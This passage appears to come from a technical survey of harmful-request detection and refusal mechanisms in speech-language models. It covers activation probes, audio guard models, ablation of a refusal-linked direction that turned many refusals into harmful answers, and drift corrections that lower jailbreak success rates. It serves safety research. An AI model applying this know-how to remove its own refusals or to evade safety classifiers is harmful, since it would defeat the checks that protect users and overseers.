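where $t_i$ is the vector for transcript $i$ and $a_i$ is the vector for its recording. The first term is the average cosine similarity of matched pairs, and the second is the average for mismatched pairs. With 636 pairs from VoiceBench, a benchmark for voice assistants, the score peaked at layer 21 of LLaMA-Omni's 32 layers.

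The U-Score subtracts the similarity of mismatched pairs so that a layer doesn't score well just because all its activations are similar. This subtraction can also hide a general offset between speech and text. For example, similarities of 0.9 for matched pairs and 0.6 for mismatched pairs give a U-Score of 0.3, but so do 0.5 and 0.2. Speech is much further from text in the second case, and a threshold set on typed requests might fail.

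The classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. Verma and colleagues trained it on English prompts from the Aegis safety dataset, converted to speech with Kokoro, an open text-to-speech model. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on speech alongside that of two detectors given the original written prompts, OMNIGUARD's own text classifier and Llama Guard 3.

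| Test set | OMNIGUARD on speech | OMNIGUARD on text | Llama Guard 3 on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIAH | 91.1% | – | – |
| SafeBench (M) | 94.4% | – | – |
| SafeBench (F) | 93.8% | – | – |
| HarmBench | 96.0% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| Forbidden Questions | 90.4% | 93.3% | 78.8% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 97.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| SaladBench | 94.2% | 90.2% | 67.0% |
| Jigsaw | 82.0% | 93.2% | 72.2% |
| AdvBench | 98.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% |

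The speech classifier averages 93.09% over all nine sets. On the six sets with text results, the averages are about 93% for the speech classifier, 92% for OMNIGUARD's text classifier and 85% for Llama Guard 3. This doesn't mean that harm is easier to detect in speech. The only text classifier the paper describes uses activations from a different and much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The written prompts also contain no recognition errors, unlike the transcripts a cascade would have to work with.

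A more serious problem is that most of these sets seem to contain only harmful prompts. Accuracy on such a set is just the share of prompts flagged, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. The high average is therefore weak evidence of how many harmless spoken requests the classifier would flag. On Jigsaw, a collection of comments labeled for toxicity that also includes benign examples, the speech classifier was 11 points less accurate than the text one. That gap could reflect false alarms, missed toxicity or both.

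Kokoro produced the training speech and most of the test speech. AIAH, which Verma and colleagues took from Yang and colleagues' study, uses a Google voice instead. The classifier's 91.1% on that set suggests that it isn't tied to one synthesizer, but this speech is synthetic too.

These results help explain why LLaMA-Omni answered so many harmful spoken requests in JALMBench. Layer 21 evidently contains enough information to identify most such requests, so a failure to recognize the words probably doesn't explain the answers on its own. It is less clear whether the model itself treats the requests as harmful, because a network trained on labeled examples can learn which words are dangerous even if the backbone makes no such distinction.

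In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) argue that models recognize the harm but still fail to refuse. They trained linear probes on six models, including Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, to distinguish benign prompts from harmful audio prompts that the model had answered. For Qwen2-Audio, the probes' AUROC rose through the middle and late layers, while the probability of words that begin refusals stayed near zero. They report a similar pattern in the other five models.

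The low refusal probability partly results from the comparison's setup. The comparison used harmful prompts that had produced unsafe answers, and it averaged the probability of refusal words over the whole answer, although those words mostly matter at the start. The probes could also have achieved their high AUROC by learning to recognize the type of recording instead of harmfulness. The harmful prompts came from jailbreak benchmarks, some with several speakers or altered audio, while the benign ones appear to be ordinary synthetic speech.

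In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026), a probe on Qwen2-Audio's activations separated clean from adversarially altered audio with an AUROC of 1.0 on 50 prompts. A simple classifier trained on the model's input spectrogram also reached 1.0, so separating the two didn't require any processing by the language model.

Liao and colleagues also use a classifier on a middle layer as a gate that switches on small added modules, which make the model refuse. Qwen2-Audio's refusals of benign spoken prompts rose by 21.9 percentage points when the modules were always on, but by 5.3 points with the gate. The gated model's rate of unsafe answers stayed below 1% on each of three jailbreak benchmarks not used in training. The benign prompts came from XSTest, which deliberately uses alarming words in harmless questions, so the gate wasn't just reacting to those words. But these prompts were again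 synthetic speech, much like the benign training prompts, and the gate could have relied on that similarity.

### How much the words alone reveal

A probe could classify spoken requests accurately while doing little more than spotting keywords. In many datasets, harmful and benign requests use different vocabularies, so a classifier that only counts words can do almost as well as one that uses activations. A near-perfect AUROC, such as the one of at least 0.997 in Qwen2.5-Omni, is therefore hard to interpret without a word-only baseline.

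Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared probes with text-only classifiers on typed prompts. The prompts came from XSTest, whose 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts share many alarming words. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families and tested them on kinds of prompts not seen in training. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters, reached 0.728. This suggests that the probes used more than the wording of these prompts.

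The probes' advantage over the text-only classifier shrank on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, where the classifier reached 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. For Llama-3.1-8B, the margin was only 0.03. Tsatsos also describes earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which word-count classifiers detected malicious prompts as well as probes did, and both failed on new kinds of data.

The probes did worst when they had to classify prompts with a fixed threshold. At the default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound alarming, so a voice assistant that used them as a filter would block about a third of such prompts. Some of these prompts may be mislabeled, since the labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process, but that is unlikely to account for errors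 on this scale.

A threshold chosen on XSTest, where it caught 90% of unsafe prompts, caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. Since it transferred this poorly between two sets of typed prompts, a threshold chosen on typed prompts could easily fail on spoken ones too.

Tsatsos found more encouraging evidence for transfer when applying each probe unchanged to two models made by further training the same base model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. A linear probe's score doesn't change when activations move at right angles to its weights. A probe might therefore still work after the fine-tuning that turns a text backbone into part of a speech-language model. But changing the input from text to speech could move the activations in ways that Tsatsos didn't test.

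### Guard models that take audio directly

Developers can fine-tune a whole audio-capable model to classify requests instead of training a small probe. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on 181,000 examples of text, images, video and audio. The guard writes out its reasoning before giving a label, which takes about 177 tokens per decision, whereas OMNIGUARD only runs a small network on activations that the main model has already computed.

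The 7-billion-parameter guard averaged an F1 score of 86.0% on five audio benchmarks. F1 combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. Qwen3-Omni, a general model with no such fine-tuning, averaged 83.6%, so the overall gain from the specialized training was small. Both models scored above 99% on AdvBench and Jailbreak-AudioBench. On the Nemotron benchmark, Qwen3-Omni scored slightly higher than the guard, 82.4% to 80.3%.

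Both did much worse on MuTox, which labels toxic speech instead of harmful requests. The guard scored 45.4%, even though its training data included MuTox examples, and Qwen3-Omni scored 35.2%. OMNIGUARD's classifier also had its lowest score on toxic comments. Recognizing an explicit request for dangerous help seems much easier than judging whether speech is abusive, so high scores on the first task aren't evidence of skill at the second.

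Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing transfer in *OMNIGUARD*, whose guard is unrelated to Verma and colleagues' detector of the same name. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on text, images and video but not audio, and it scored an F1 of 65.1% on audio. Versions trained with audio but without one of the other types of data averaged 64.6%. The paper attributes the lower average to the version trained without text, which did worse on spoken versions of written prompts. Training on typed prompts thus seems to help a guard classify spoken ones.

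That is some evidence for transfer, but it doesn't show that a fixed text-trained probe would work, because fine-tuning changed the whole model, and images and video may have contributed to the result. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Omni could already classify speech fairly well, with an F1 of 78.8% on the spoken version of a text benchmark. The reported numbers also have problems. Audio accuracy in the transfer experiment is above 90%, higher than the fully trained guard's accuracy on either audio benchmark in the main results, and the average F1 across data types excludes audio.

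Some harm in audio comes from the voice or other sounds rather than the words. Kang, Fang and Li (2026) give examples in *AudioGuard*, such as sexual content in a child's voice, an imitation of a public figure, and sounds of distress. Their system transcribes the speech and classifies the transcript, while a separate detector looks for risky voices and sounds. They argue that training one audio model to do everything would require expensive labels for both content and sound, and that different services need different rules. A text-trained probe could at best replace the transcript classifier, because typed training data contains no examples of harmful voices or sounds.

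Kang and colleagues report better accuracy than GPT-Audio and Gemini 3, with about half Gemini's latency. However, their benchmark may favor this design because they kept only unsafe clips that existing transcript-based moderation had failed to flag under ordinary transcription errors.

### A direct test of transfer

Testing transfer properly would require a probe that was not trained or tuned on speech. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), which tests transfer between languages, is a good model. It trains a probe only on English prompts, selects the layer that works best in English, and uses the same probe to score every other language. For speech, researchers would fit the probe, choose the layer and set the threshold using typed requests, then leave all three unchanged for the spoken versions.

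The spoken and typed requests should have the same wording and come in matched harmful and benign pairs, like those in XSTest. The best model to start with would be one whose developers left the backbone frozen, followed by one with a fine-tuned backbone. The probe should use the last token of the chat template, which is present for both spoken and typed requests, because averages over audio positions and over typed words may differ for reasons unrelated to harm.

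Any typed instruction has to be the same in both conditions, or absent. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) omits instructions because text placed before the audio can influence the activations at the audio positions. Yang and colleagues also found that a typed instruction greatly increased Qwen2-Audio's harmful answers to spoken questions.

If a text-trained probe failed on speech, several comparisons would help explain why. Researchers could transcribe each recording with Whisper, give the transcript to the same model as text, and apply the probe to that too. If the probe did worse on the transcript than on the original text, that would suggest recognition errors. If it did worse still on the speech, that would suggest a change in the activations. A second probe trained on speech would show how much harm information the text-trained probe had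 missed. Comparing both probes with a word-only classifier run on the transcripts and a sound-only classifier run on the spectrograms would show how much the probes had gained from the backbone.

Human recordings are important here because every detector whose training voices are known was trained on synthetic speech. Peng and colleagues found similar rates of harmful answers for human and synthetic voices, but a probe's scores could still differ between the two. Each speaker should record both harmful and benign requests, so that the voice doesn't reveal the label, and the speakers should vary in accent and recording conditions.

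The results should include AUROC as well as the catch rate and false alarm rate at the threshold set on text. XSTest has only 200 unsafe prompts, so a catch rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points would take roughly 860 harmful requests. Comparing the typed and spoken versions of each request would make better use of a smaller set, because it would show which requests the probe caught in text but missed in speech.

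## What happens when the harmful-versus-benign direction is removed

Probes can tell harmful spoken requests from benign ones using a model's activations, but the model may not use that distinction when it refuses. Foo and Lee tested this in five speech-language models by removing the direction that separates the two kinds of request and measuring how much less the model leaned toward refusing. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at layer 16 of the backbone erased most or all of the lean toward refusal, while removing a direction fitted at the projector had almost no effect.

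Foo and Lee used 588 matched pairs of harmful and benign requests in 14 categories, all read word for word by synthetic voices. They fitted a direction separating harmful from benign requests at the projector and at several backbone layers, then removed each direction and measured the change. For four of the models, they tested the directions on categories of harm left out of the fitting, so a direction couldn't succeed just by capturing the vocabulary of fraud, for example. Audio Flamingo 3 refused too few requests for this, so they fitted and tested its direction on the same 41 refused prompts, which probably makes the effect look larger.

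Arditi and colleagues removed their direction at every layer and position at once, so later layers could not restore it. Foo and Lee mostly removed a direction at one layer, which makes it possible to compare layers. But later layers could then restore the direction, so a small effect at one layer is harder to interpret.

### The refusal margin

Foo and Lee measure refusal from the scores of the first output token. The refusal margin is

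$$G(x) = S_{\text{refuse}}(x) - S_{\text{comply}}(x),$$

where $S_{\text{refuse}}$ combines the scores of tokens that open refusals and $S_{\text{comply}}$ combines those of tokens that open compliant answers. A positive margin means that the model leans toward refusing. The effect of an ablation is $\Delta G = G_{\text{ablated}} - G_{\text{original}}$, so a negative value means a weaker lean.

Here is an invented example, which combines the scores in each group by taking their average.

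| First token | Score before ablation | Score after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" (refusal) | 8 | 4 |
| "Unfortunately" (refusal) | 4 | 2 |
| "Sure" (compliance) | 3 | 5 |
| "Here" (compliance) | 1 | 3 |
| "Could" (neither) | 6 | 6 |

Before ablation, the refusing tokens have an average score of 6 and the compliant ones 2, so the margin is +4. Afterwards the averages are 3 and 4, so the margin is −1, a change of −5. Token scores are on a logarithmic scale, so this change divides the odds of a typical refusing opener against a typical compliant one by $e^5$, or about 150.

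The last row shows a weakness of the measure. After ablation the margin is negative, which suggests compliance, but the highest-scoring token is "Could", and the model would probably ask something like "Could you repeat that?" Arditi and colleagues use a different measure, the log-odds that the first token is a refusal token rather than any other. In this example it would fall from about 2.0 to −2.2, with "Could" counted as a non-refusal token both before and after ablation.

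Both measures also depend on the first token having a clear meaning. For Llama-3, Arditi and colleagues use the single token "I", as in "I cannot", but "I" can also begin "I can help with that". With speech, "Sorry" is ambiguous too, since a model may be apologizing for not making out the request.

### Where the margin changes in Qwen2.5-Omni

The table gives the main results for Qwen2.5-Omni. The last column converts each change into odds, as in the example.

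| What Foo and Lee removed | Change in margin | Odds of a refusing opener divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Direction at the projector | −0.013 | 1.01 |
| Direction at layer 8 | −0.10 | 1.1 |
| Directions at layers 8 to 15 together | −6.01 | about 400 |
| Direction at layer 16 | −7.10 | about 1,200 |
| All output from the audio encoder | −4.7 | about 110 |

The model's average margin on harmful requests was 6.85 in a separate run, so a change of −7.10 would bring it to roughly zero. Removing random directions had almost no effect. At layers 8 to 15, for example, it changed the margin by an average of −0.01.

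A spoken request can reach the backbone only through the projector, so the tiny effect of removing the direction there doesn't mean that the projector's output lacks information about harmfulness. When Foo and Lee replaced the encoder's output with zeros, the margin dropped by 4.7. They found that no single direction fitted to the projector's averaged output matters much for refusal. Removing up to 16 directions at once also had little effect, less than 2% of the effect at layer 16.

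Averaging over the clip may explain this. A four-second request can contain one dangerous word lasting a third of a second, and the average mixes that word's few vectors with all the others. A request's harmfulness also depends on how its words fit together, and the projector mostly supplies the input the backbone uses to work that out. Foo and Lee acknowledge that their test could miss signals spread over many directions, tied to particular moments in the clip, or nonlinear.

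Removing one direction at layer 16 had a larger effect than removing the sound altogether, but this doesn't show that layer 16 matters more than the audio. Without sound, the model has no request to comply with. It may apologize for not hearing anything, which would keep the margin positive even though the model isn't refusing a harmful request.

The result also doesn't show that layer 16 computes the refusal. Layers 9 to 15 could compute it and write it along the direction, with layer 16 just passing it on. Removing the direction at layer 16 would have the same effect either way. Foo and Lee therefore claim only that the margin depends on this direction in the middle-to-late layers.

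### Why harm is readable at layer 8 but removing it there does little

At layer 8, a linear classifier can separate Foo and Lee's harmful and benign requests almost perfectly, but removing the harmful-versus-benign direction at that layer changes the margin by only −0.10. An auditor who used only probes might therefore overestimate layer 8's role in refusal.

One possible reason is that later layers don't use this information. The probe may be detecting only differences in topic and vocabulary. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) studied the same problem in text models by removing linguistic properties, such as part of speech, from their representations. A probe's accuracy on a property did not reliably predict whether the model used that property for its main task.

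A probe's accuracy at a layer doesn't show whether that layer's activations affect the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. At the final layer, probes could recover the count from the activations for the parts of the image containing the objects, but changing those activations didn't affect the answer. At middle layers, changing them did affect the answer, although probes could recover little about the count.

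Adding a direction can also fail to change the output, even when probes can read it almost perfectly. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of text models, at eight points in their training. Probes read the target information with an AUROC of at least 0.990 throughout. Steering along the same direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, and in four others it pushed the answers the wrong way. These models had no safety training and the tasks didn't involve refusals, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens with harmful speech.

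The other possible reason is that the model does use harm information from layer 8 but can rebuild it after the ablation. If $\delta$ is the difference between the average harmful and benign activations and $r$ is $\delta$ scaled to length 1, the difference after ablation is $\delta - (\delta \cdot r)\,r = 0$, so the two averages become identical. But the words of the request are still present in the activations at other positions, and attention in later layers can combine them again and write a new harm signal.

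Other work has found that language models can partly make up for lost components. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), disabling one attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter text model increased the effect of another. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later components always counteract an earlier one, and that removing the earlier component also removes this counteracting effect. On this account, compensation doesn't require anything to switch on after the removal.

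Suppose a component adds 5 to the refusal margin and causes a later component to subtract 2. Removing the first component eliminates both effects, so the margin drops by only 3 and the component looks less important than it is. Ahmad and colleagues tested four text models on true-or-false statements and found that 68 of 81 later directions responded in proportion to the earlier component, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it.

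This kind of opposition probably can't explain the whole result at layer 8. Ahmad and colleagues could still detect the important components clearly, since reversing the signal in one or two neurons removed 53% to 57% of the total effect. Opposition would have to cancel almost all of an effect to shrink it from around −7 to −0.10. It seems more likely that the model rebuilds the signal from the words or doesn't use the layer-8 direction at all.

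To test whether later layers restore the signal removed at layer 8, Foo and Lee removed the direction at layers 8 to 15 together, using the direction fitted at each layer. The margin fell by 6.01, or 85% of the drop from removing the direction at layer 16 alone in the same run. This is consistent with restoration, but removing the direction at layer 15 alone already has a large effect, so layer 15 could account for most of the result. Removing the directions only at layers 8 to 12 would be a better test. Researchers could also remove the layer-8 direction and measure how much of the usual signal reappears at layer 16.

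An added refusal module can use information that the model itself doesn't use for refusal, because the module's gate only needs to be able to read that information. Across six speech-language models, the gated refusal modules of Liao and colleagues cut unsafe answers from 17.9% to 2.6% on average on jailbreak benchmarks that weren't in the training data.

### When a lower margin doesn't lead to a harmful answer

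In each of the other models, removing a direction at a middle or late layer of the backbone also had a far larger effect than removing one at the audio interface. The table shows the layer with the largest effect.

| Model | Harmful requests refused at baseline | Average margin at baseline | Largest change in margin | Change at the interface | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
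| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 (layer 16) | −0.013 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 (layer 18) | −0.004 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 (layer 20) | – | 24% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 (layer 20) | +0.40 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 (layer 20) | −0.07 | 0% |

DeSTA2.5-Audio's small change at the interface is weak evidence about audio. Foo and Lee removed a direction from the Q-Former's output, but the model can also receive a transcript as text, which that ablation wouldn't affect.

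A larger drop in margin does not necessarily turn more refusals into harmful answers, as the last column shows. Ablation lowered the margin more in Ultravox than in Qwen2.5-Omni, but it turned only 10% of Ultravox's refusals into harmful answers, compared with 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's. DeSTA2.5-Audio's margin fell by 6.03, and none of its refusals became harmful answers.

Part of the explanation may be that Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio started with higher margins. Subtracting the change from the baseline gives about +5.4 for Ultravox and +2.2 for DeSTA2.5-Audio, so both would still lean toward refusing, and about −0.3 for Qwen2.5-Omni. These are only rough estimates because the baselines and changes come from separate runs. They also don't explain all the differences, since Voxtral and Audio Flamingo 3 are further toward compliance than Qwen2.5-Omni, at about −1.5 and −1.3, yet fewer of their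 refusals became harmful answers.

A model can also begin with a compliant word and still refuse, or give a vague answer. On Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee compared the sign of the margin with labels for the full answers. The two agreed on 81% of 180 answers, and on 97% of those with a margin above 3 or below −3. The sign was least reliable on the answers the experiment was about, the 60 given to harmful requests after ablation. Their margins were close to zero, and agreement was only 70%. Some of this difference may come from the judges, because Claude Opus 4.8 labeled the unablated answers and a HarmBench classifier labeled the ablated ones.

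Removing a direction could suppress the usual opening words of a refusal without changing much else. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) separated a refusal direction in a small text model into features. One feature, which writes the opening token, accounted for the direction's causal effect. Another was active in 97% of refusals, but amplifying it produced no apologies. Arditi and colleagues guard against directions that only control the output words by rejecting candidates from the last fifth of the layers. In Foo and Lee's models, the largest effects appear before the very end of the backbone, which makes it less likely that removal only suppresses opening words but doesn't rule it out.

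The method also needs a model that refuses requests, so Foo and Lee dropped a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, which refused almost none. Their results therefore can't explain why it answered so many of the spoken requests in JALMBench. Only Qwen2.5-Omni, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio met the minimum safety level Foo and Lee had set in advance.

### Why Foo and Lee call the direction refusal-linked

Foo and Lee call the direction "refusal-linked", although they derive it from a contrast between harmful and benign requests. Like Arditi and colleagues' contrast, theirs mixes harmfulness with refusal, because Qwen2.5-Omni refused every harmful test request. They also read the backbone at the last position of the prompt, which Zhao and colleagues linked more to refusal than to harmfulness.

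The harmful and benign requests also differ in form. When natural benign prompts replaced the matched ones, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, which suggests that much of the original effect depended on how the benign requests were written. However, natural prompts vary in topic, length and style, which could also have made the fitted direction less precise, so this test alone does not show that three quarters of the effect came from the prompts' form.

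Foo and Lee also split benign requests into two groups eight times, each time fitting a direction between the groups. These directions should contain no harm signal. Removing them changed the margin by an average of 0.47 in absolute value and by 1.89 at most, slightly more than the 1.79 found with natural benign prompts. The average effect was much smaller than 1.79, so the natural-prompt result probably isn't just noise, but it is far less convincing than the −7.10 result.

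With two other synthetic voices, ablation lowered the margin by 2.86 and 2.93 on XSTest's alarming but harmless prompts, and by 6.75 and 7.58 on the unsafe contrasts. The direction seems to reflect alarming wording or a general tendency to refuse as well as real harmfulness, because removing it should otherwise have had little effect on the safe prompts.

Ablation could also exaggerate the importance of the harm signal. It sets the component along the direction to zero, which is not necessarily halfway between harmful and benign requests. Suppose harmful requests have an average component of 9 and benign ones 5. Setting a typical harmful request's component to zero moves it by 9 units, although the gap between the groups is only 4, so it ends up well beyond a typical benign request. Ahmad and colleagues point out this problem for ablation in general. Foo and Lee's matched pairs would allow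 a fairer test, in which each harmful request gets the component of its benign partner instead of zero.

To distinguish harmfulness from refusal more directly, researchers would need spoken versions of the cases Zhao and colleagues used: harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Voxtral and Audio Flamingo 3 would be useful because they answer about a third or more of the harmful requests.

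### Using a direction from text on speech

Foo and Lee also fitted a direction on typed requests, using only Qwen2.5-Omni's text backbone, and removed it while the full model processed speech. This lowered the margin 0.99 times as much as removing the direction fitted on speech. On typed requests, removing the speech-fitted direction had 0.73 times the effect of removing the text-fitted one. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76, or an angle of about 40 degrees.

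The 0.99 figure is higher than the angle alone would suggest. If the margin responded linearly and only the speech-fitted direction mattered, removing another direction at a cosine of 0.76 would produce 0.76², or 0.58, of the effect. Removing the text-fitted direction produced much more than that, so what the two directions share must matter more than where they differ. The speech-fitted direction may include variation in sound that has little to do with refusal, which would also explain why it did worse on text than the text-fitted direction did on speech.

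This is good evidence that Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals of spoken and typed requests depend on largely the same internal signal. But the test was easy, because the synthetic voices read the same words as the typed requests. When the spoken requests were paraphrases, the text-fitted direction had only 0.75 of the effect. The difference between layer 16 and the projector persisted with three other synthetic voices, but Foo and Lee tested no human recordings. Hesitations, an unfamiliar accent or a misheard word could weaken the signal at a stage before refusal. Fine-tuning the backbone further could also change how well directions transfer.

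A direction that works for removal may work poorly for steering. Lin and colleagues found that adding a harmful-versus-safe direction fitted on speech didn't reliably make models refuse.

### Why this doesn't show that a text-trained probe would work

Ablation and probing use the direction differently, so the 0.99 isn't evidence that a harmfulness probe trained on text would work on speech. Unlike ablation, a probe needs a threshold and depends on the sign of $r$. Replacing $r$ with $-r$ leaves the ablated activation unchanged, but it would reverse a probe's ranking of every pair of requests.

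A large ablation effect on harmful requests also doesn't show where benign requests lie along the direction. Suppose spoken harmful and benign requests both have an average component of +5 along the text-fitted direction, with the same spread. Removing the direction could greatly reduce refusals of harmful requests, even though a probe using it would have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

Something similar happens with images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) used refusal directions from text to steer three models that accept images. At most layers, steering made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the directions carried over to some extent. But at layer 10 of Gemma 3, steering made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. The activations for both safe and unsafe images projected strongly onto the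 refusal direction, apparently because a component common to all images pointed the same way.

D'Incà and colleagues reduced the problem by subtracting $\mu$, the average activation for randomly colored images. The subtraction changes every projection by the same amount, since $(h - \mu) \cdot r = h \cdot r - \mu \cdot r$, so it can fix a badly placed threshold but not a poor ranking. Their measure of separation rose after the subtraction, but it uses cosine similarity, which also depends on the length of each activation.

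Thresholds often fail to carry over even between different kinds of text. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a detector across 20 domains of text. Its AUROC averaged 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 when the direction came from a different one, so it ranked examples almost as well. But a threshold set to give 5% false alarms in one domain typically gave 7% in another, and 26% to 31% in the worst cases. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) similarly found that thresholds chosen on curated prompts gave too many false alarms on prompts from real users. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) also reports shifts in text that made the threshold unreliable but didn't affect the ranking.

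The ranking can deteriorate too, especially when harmful and benign requests are similar. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), activation-based detectors reached an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad set of typed prompts, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on closely matched harmful and benign prompts. Even with a new threshold chosen on matched prompts, their error rate was 23% to 33%. The near-perfect separation at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni could also shrink if the benign requests were harder to tell apart from the harmful ones.

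## Correcting the shift between text and speech activations

If speech shifts every request's activations by about the same amount, researchers can estimate that shift from pairs of typed and spoken requests and subtract it. In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this approach, which they call ReGap, on three models that accept text, images, audio and video. With ReGap, the attack success rate on spoken requests fell from 56.6% to 8.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and from 20.8% to 8.8% for Qwen3-Omni-30B. They argue that the shift blurs the model's refusal signal, but most of their evidence pools speech with images and video.

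### A refusal direction and a drift direction

The refusal direction comes only from typed requests. Guo and colleagues ran each model on the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, sorted them by whether the model refused or answered, and subtracted the average activations at each layer:

$$r = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}.$$

Both groups consist of harmful requests, but models refuse most of AdvBench, so there are few answered requests to average. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90% of these requests when they were typed, so for that model $\mu_{\text{answered}}$ would average fewer than 52 requests. Guo and colleagues don't give the group sizes for their own models.

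To estimate the drift, they took 472 harmful requests from Omni-SafetyBench, a benchmark that presents each request in many forms, and averaged the displacement from the typed version $x_t$ to the other version $x_o$:

$$g_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x_t,\,x_o)} \big(h(x_o) - h(x_t)\big).$$

They then removed the part of this vector that lies along the refusal direction:

$$g = g_{\text{raw}} - \frac{g_{\text{raw}} \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r.$$

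In an invented two-dimensional example, the activations of typed requests average (5, 1) when the model refuses and (1, 1) when it answers. The difference is $r$ = (4, 0), so the first coordinate measures the lean toward refusal. Speech shifts the activations by (−2, 3) on average. The dot product of this shift with $r$ is −8, and $\lVert r \rVert^2$ is 16, so the part of the shift along $r$ is −0.5$r$, or (−2, 0). Removing it leaves $g$ = (0, 3).

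| One harmful request | Activation | Lean toward refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | (4, 1) | 4 |
| Spoken | (2, 4) | 2 |
| Spoken, after subtracting $g$ | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Spoken, after restoring the loss along $r$ | (4, 4) | 4 |

Subtracting $g$ doesn't change the lean toward refusal at that layer, because $g$ is perpendicular to $r$. Any gain has to come from later layers. Suppose a later layer adds 2 to the first coordinate of harmful requests, but only when the second coordinate is below 2, as it is for typed text. That layer would leave the spoken request at (2, 4) but move the corrected one from (2, 1) to (4, 1), doubling its lean toward refusal. It would also move the typed request from (4, 1) to (6, 1), so the gap of 2 along $r$ caused by speech would remain.

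The last row shows ShiftDC, a simpler method developed for images. ShiftDC compares each input's activations with those of a text version and restores whatever was lost along $r$. This moves the activations directly toward refusal but leaves the rest of the shift uncorrected.

Guo and colleagues compute the drift vector by averaging over all types of input in the benchmark, so images and video contribute to the vector that they subtract from spoken requests. They acknowledge that a separate vector for each type might work better.

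### What happens as the drift grows

To test whether drift weakens the refusal signal, Guo and colleagues gave every non-text harmful request a drift score, $h \cdot g$, and a refusal score, $h \cdot r$. Among requests with similar drift scores, they used the silhouette coefficient to measure how well the refusal score separated refused requests from answered ones. The coefficient compares each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group, so 1 means clean separation and values near 0 mean the groups overlap. In all three models, separation fell and attack success rose as the drift score increased.

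This trend may partly reflect the difference between images and speech. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, the one model the paper plots in detail, image-only requests had the largest drift, and there is no separate curve for speech. The measure also compares two groups of harmful requests, so it can't show whether drift makes it harder for a harmfulness probe to tell harmful requests from benign ones.

Guo and colleagues next changed the drift directly by replacing $h$ with $h - \lambda g$ at every layer while the model processed the input. Larger values of $\lambda$ generally lowered attack success. In Qwen3-Omni, the correction also made refused and answered requests easier to separate again. Small corrections sometimes improved performance on ordinary tasks, but large ones damaged it.

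This is better evidence that drift contributes to harmful answers than the trend is. But the paper doesn't report subtracting a random vector of the same length, so part of the effect could come from disturbing the activations in general. Foo and Lee ran that control for their own interventions and found that random directions had very little effect.

Guo and colleagues also measured how later layers responded. They applied a small correction to the earlier layers and computed how much the activation moved along the refusal direction:

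$$S = \frac{\tilde{h} \cdot r - h_0 \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert},$$

where $h_0$ is the original activation and $\tilde{h}$ the one after the correction. In the invented example, $S$ would be 2. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, $S$ rose through the middle and late layers for harmful inputs and changed little for benign ones. It rose most for the harmful inputs that the model had originally answered. This suggests that the model still had information about the harm in those inputs, and that the drift kept it from producing a refusal.

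### Adjusting the correction for each request

ReGap uses $S$ to choose between two strengths of correction. It first runs the input with $\lambda = 0.1$ and compares $S$ with a preset threshold. Inputs with $S$ above the threshold get the stronger correction, and the others get the weaker one. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on speech combined with text, the strengths are 0.20 and −0.10. The negative value moves those inputs slightly further from text.

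On speech combined with text, the threshold correctly classified 99.2% of inputs as harmful or benign for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and 91.6% for Qwen3-Omni. The benign inputs came from a general instruction dataset, so they probably differed from the harmful ones in topic and wording as well as in harmfulness.

The table gives the audio results. The first two columns show attack success rates on Omni-SafetyBench, and the third shows the rate on AudioJailBench, a set of spoken prompts designed to get around refusals. MMAU tests audio understanding with ordinary questions.

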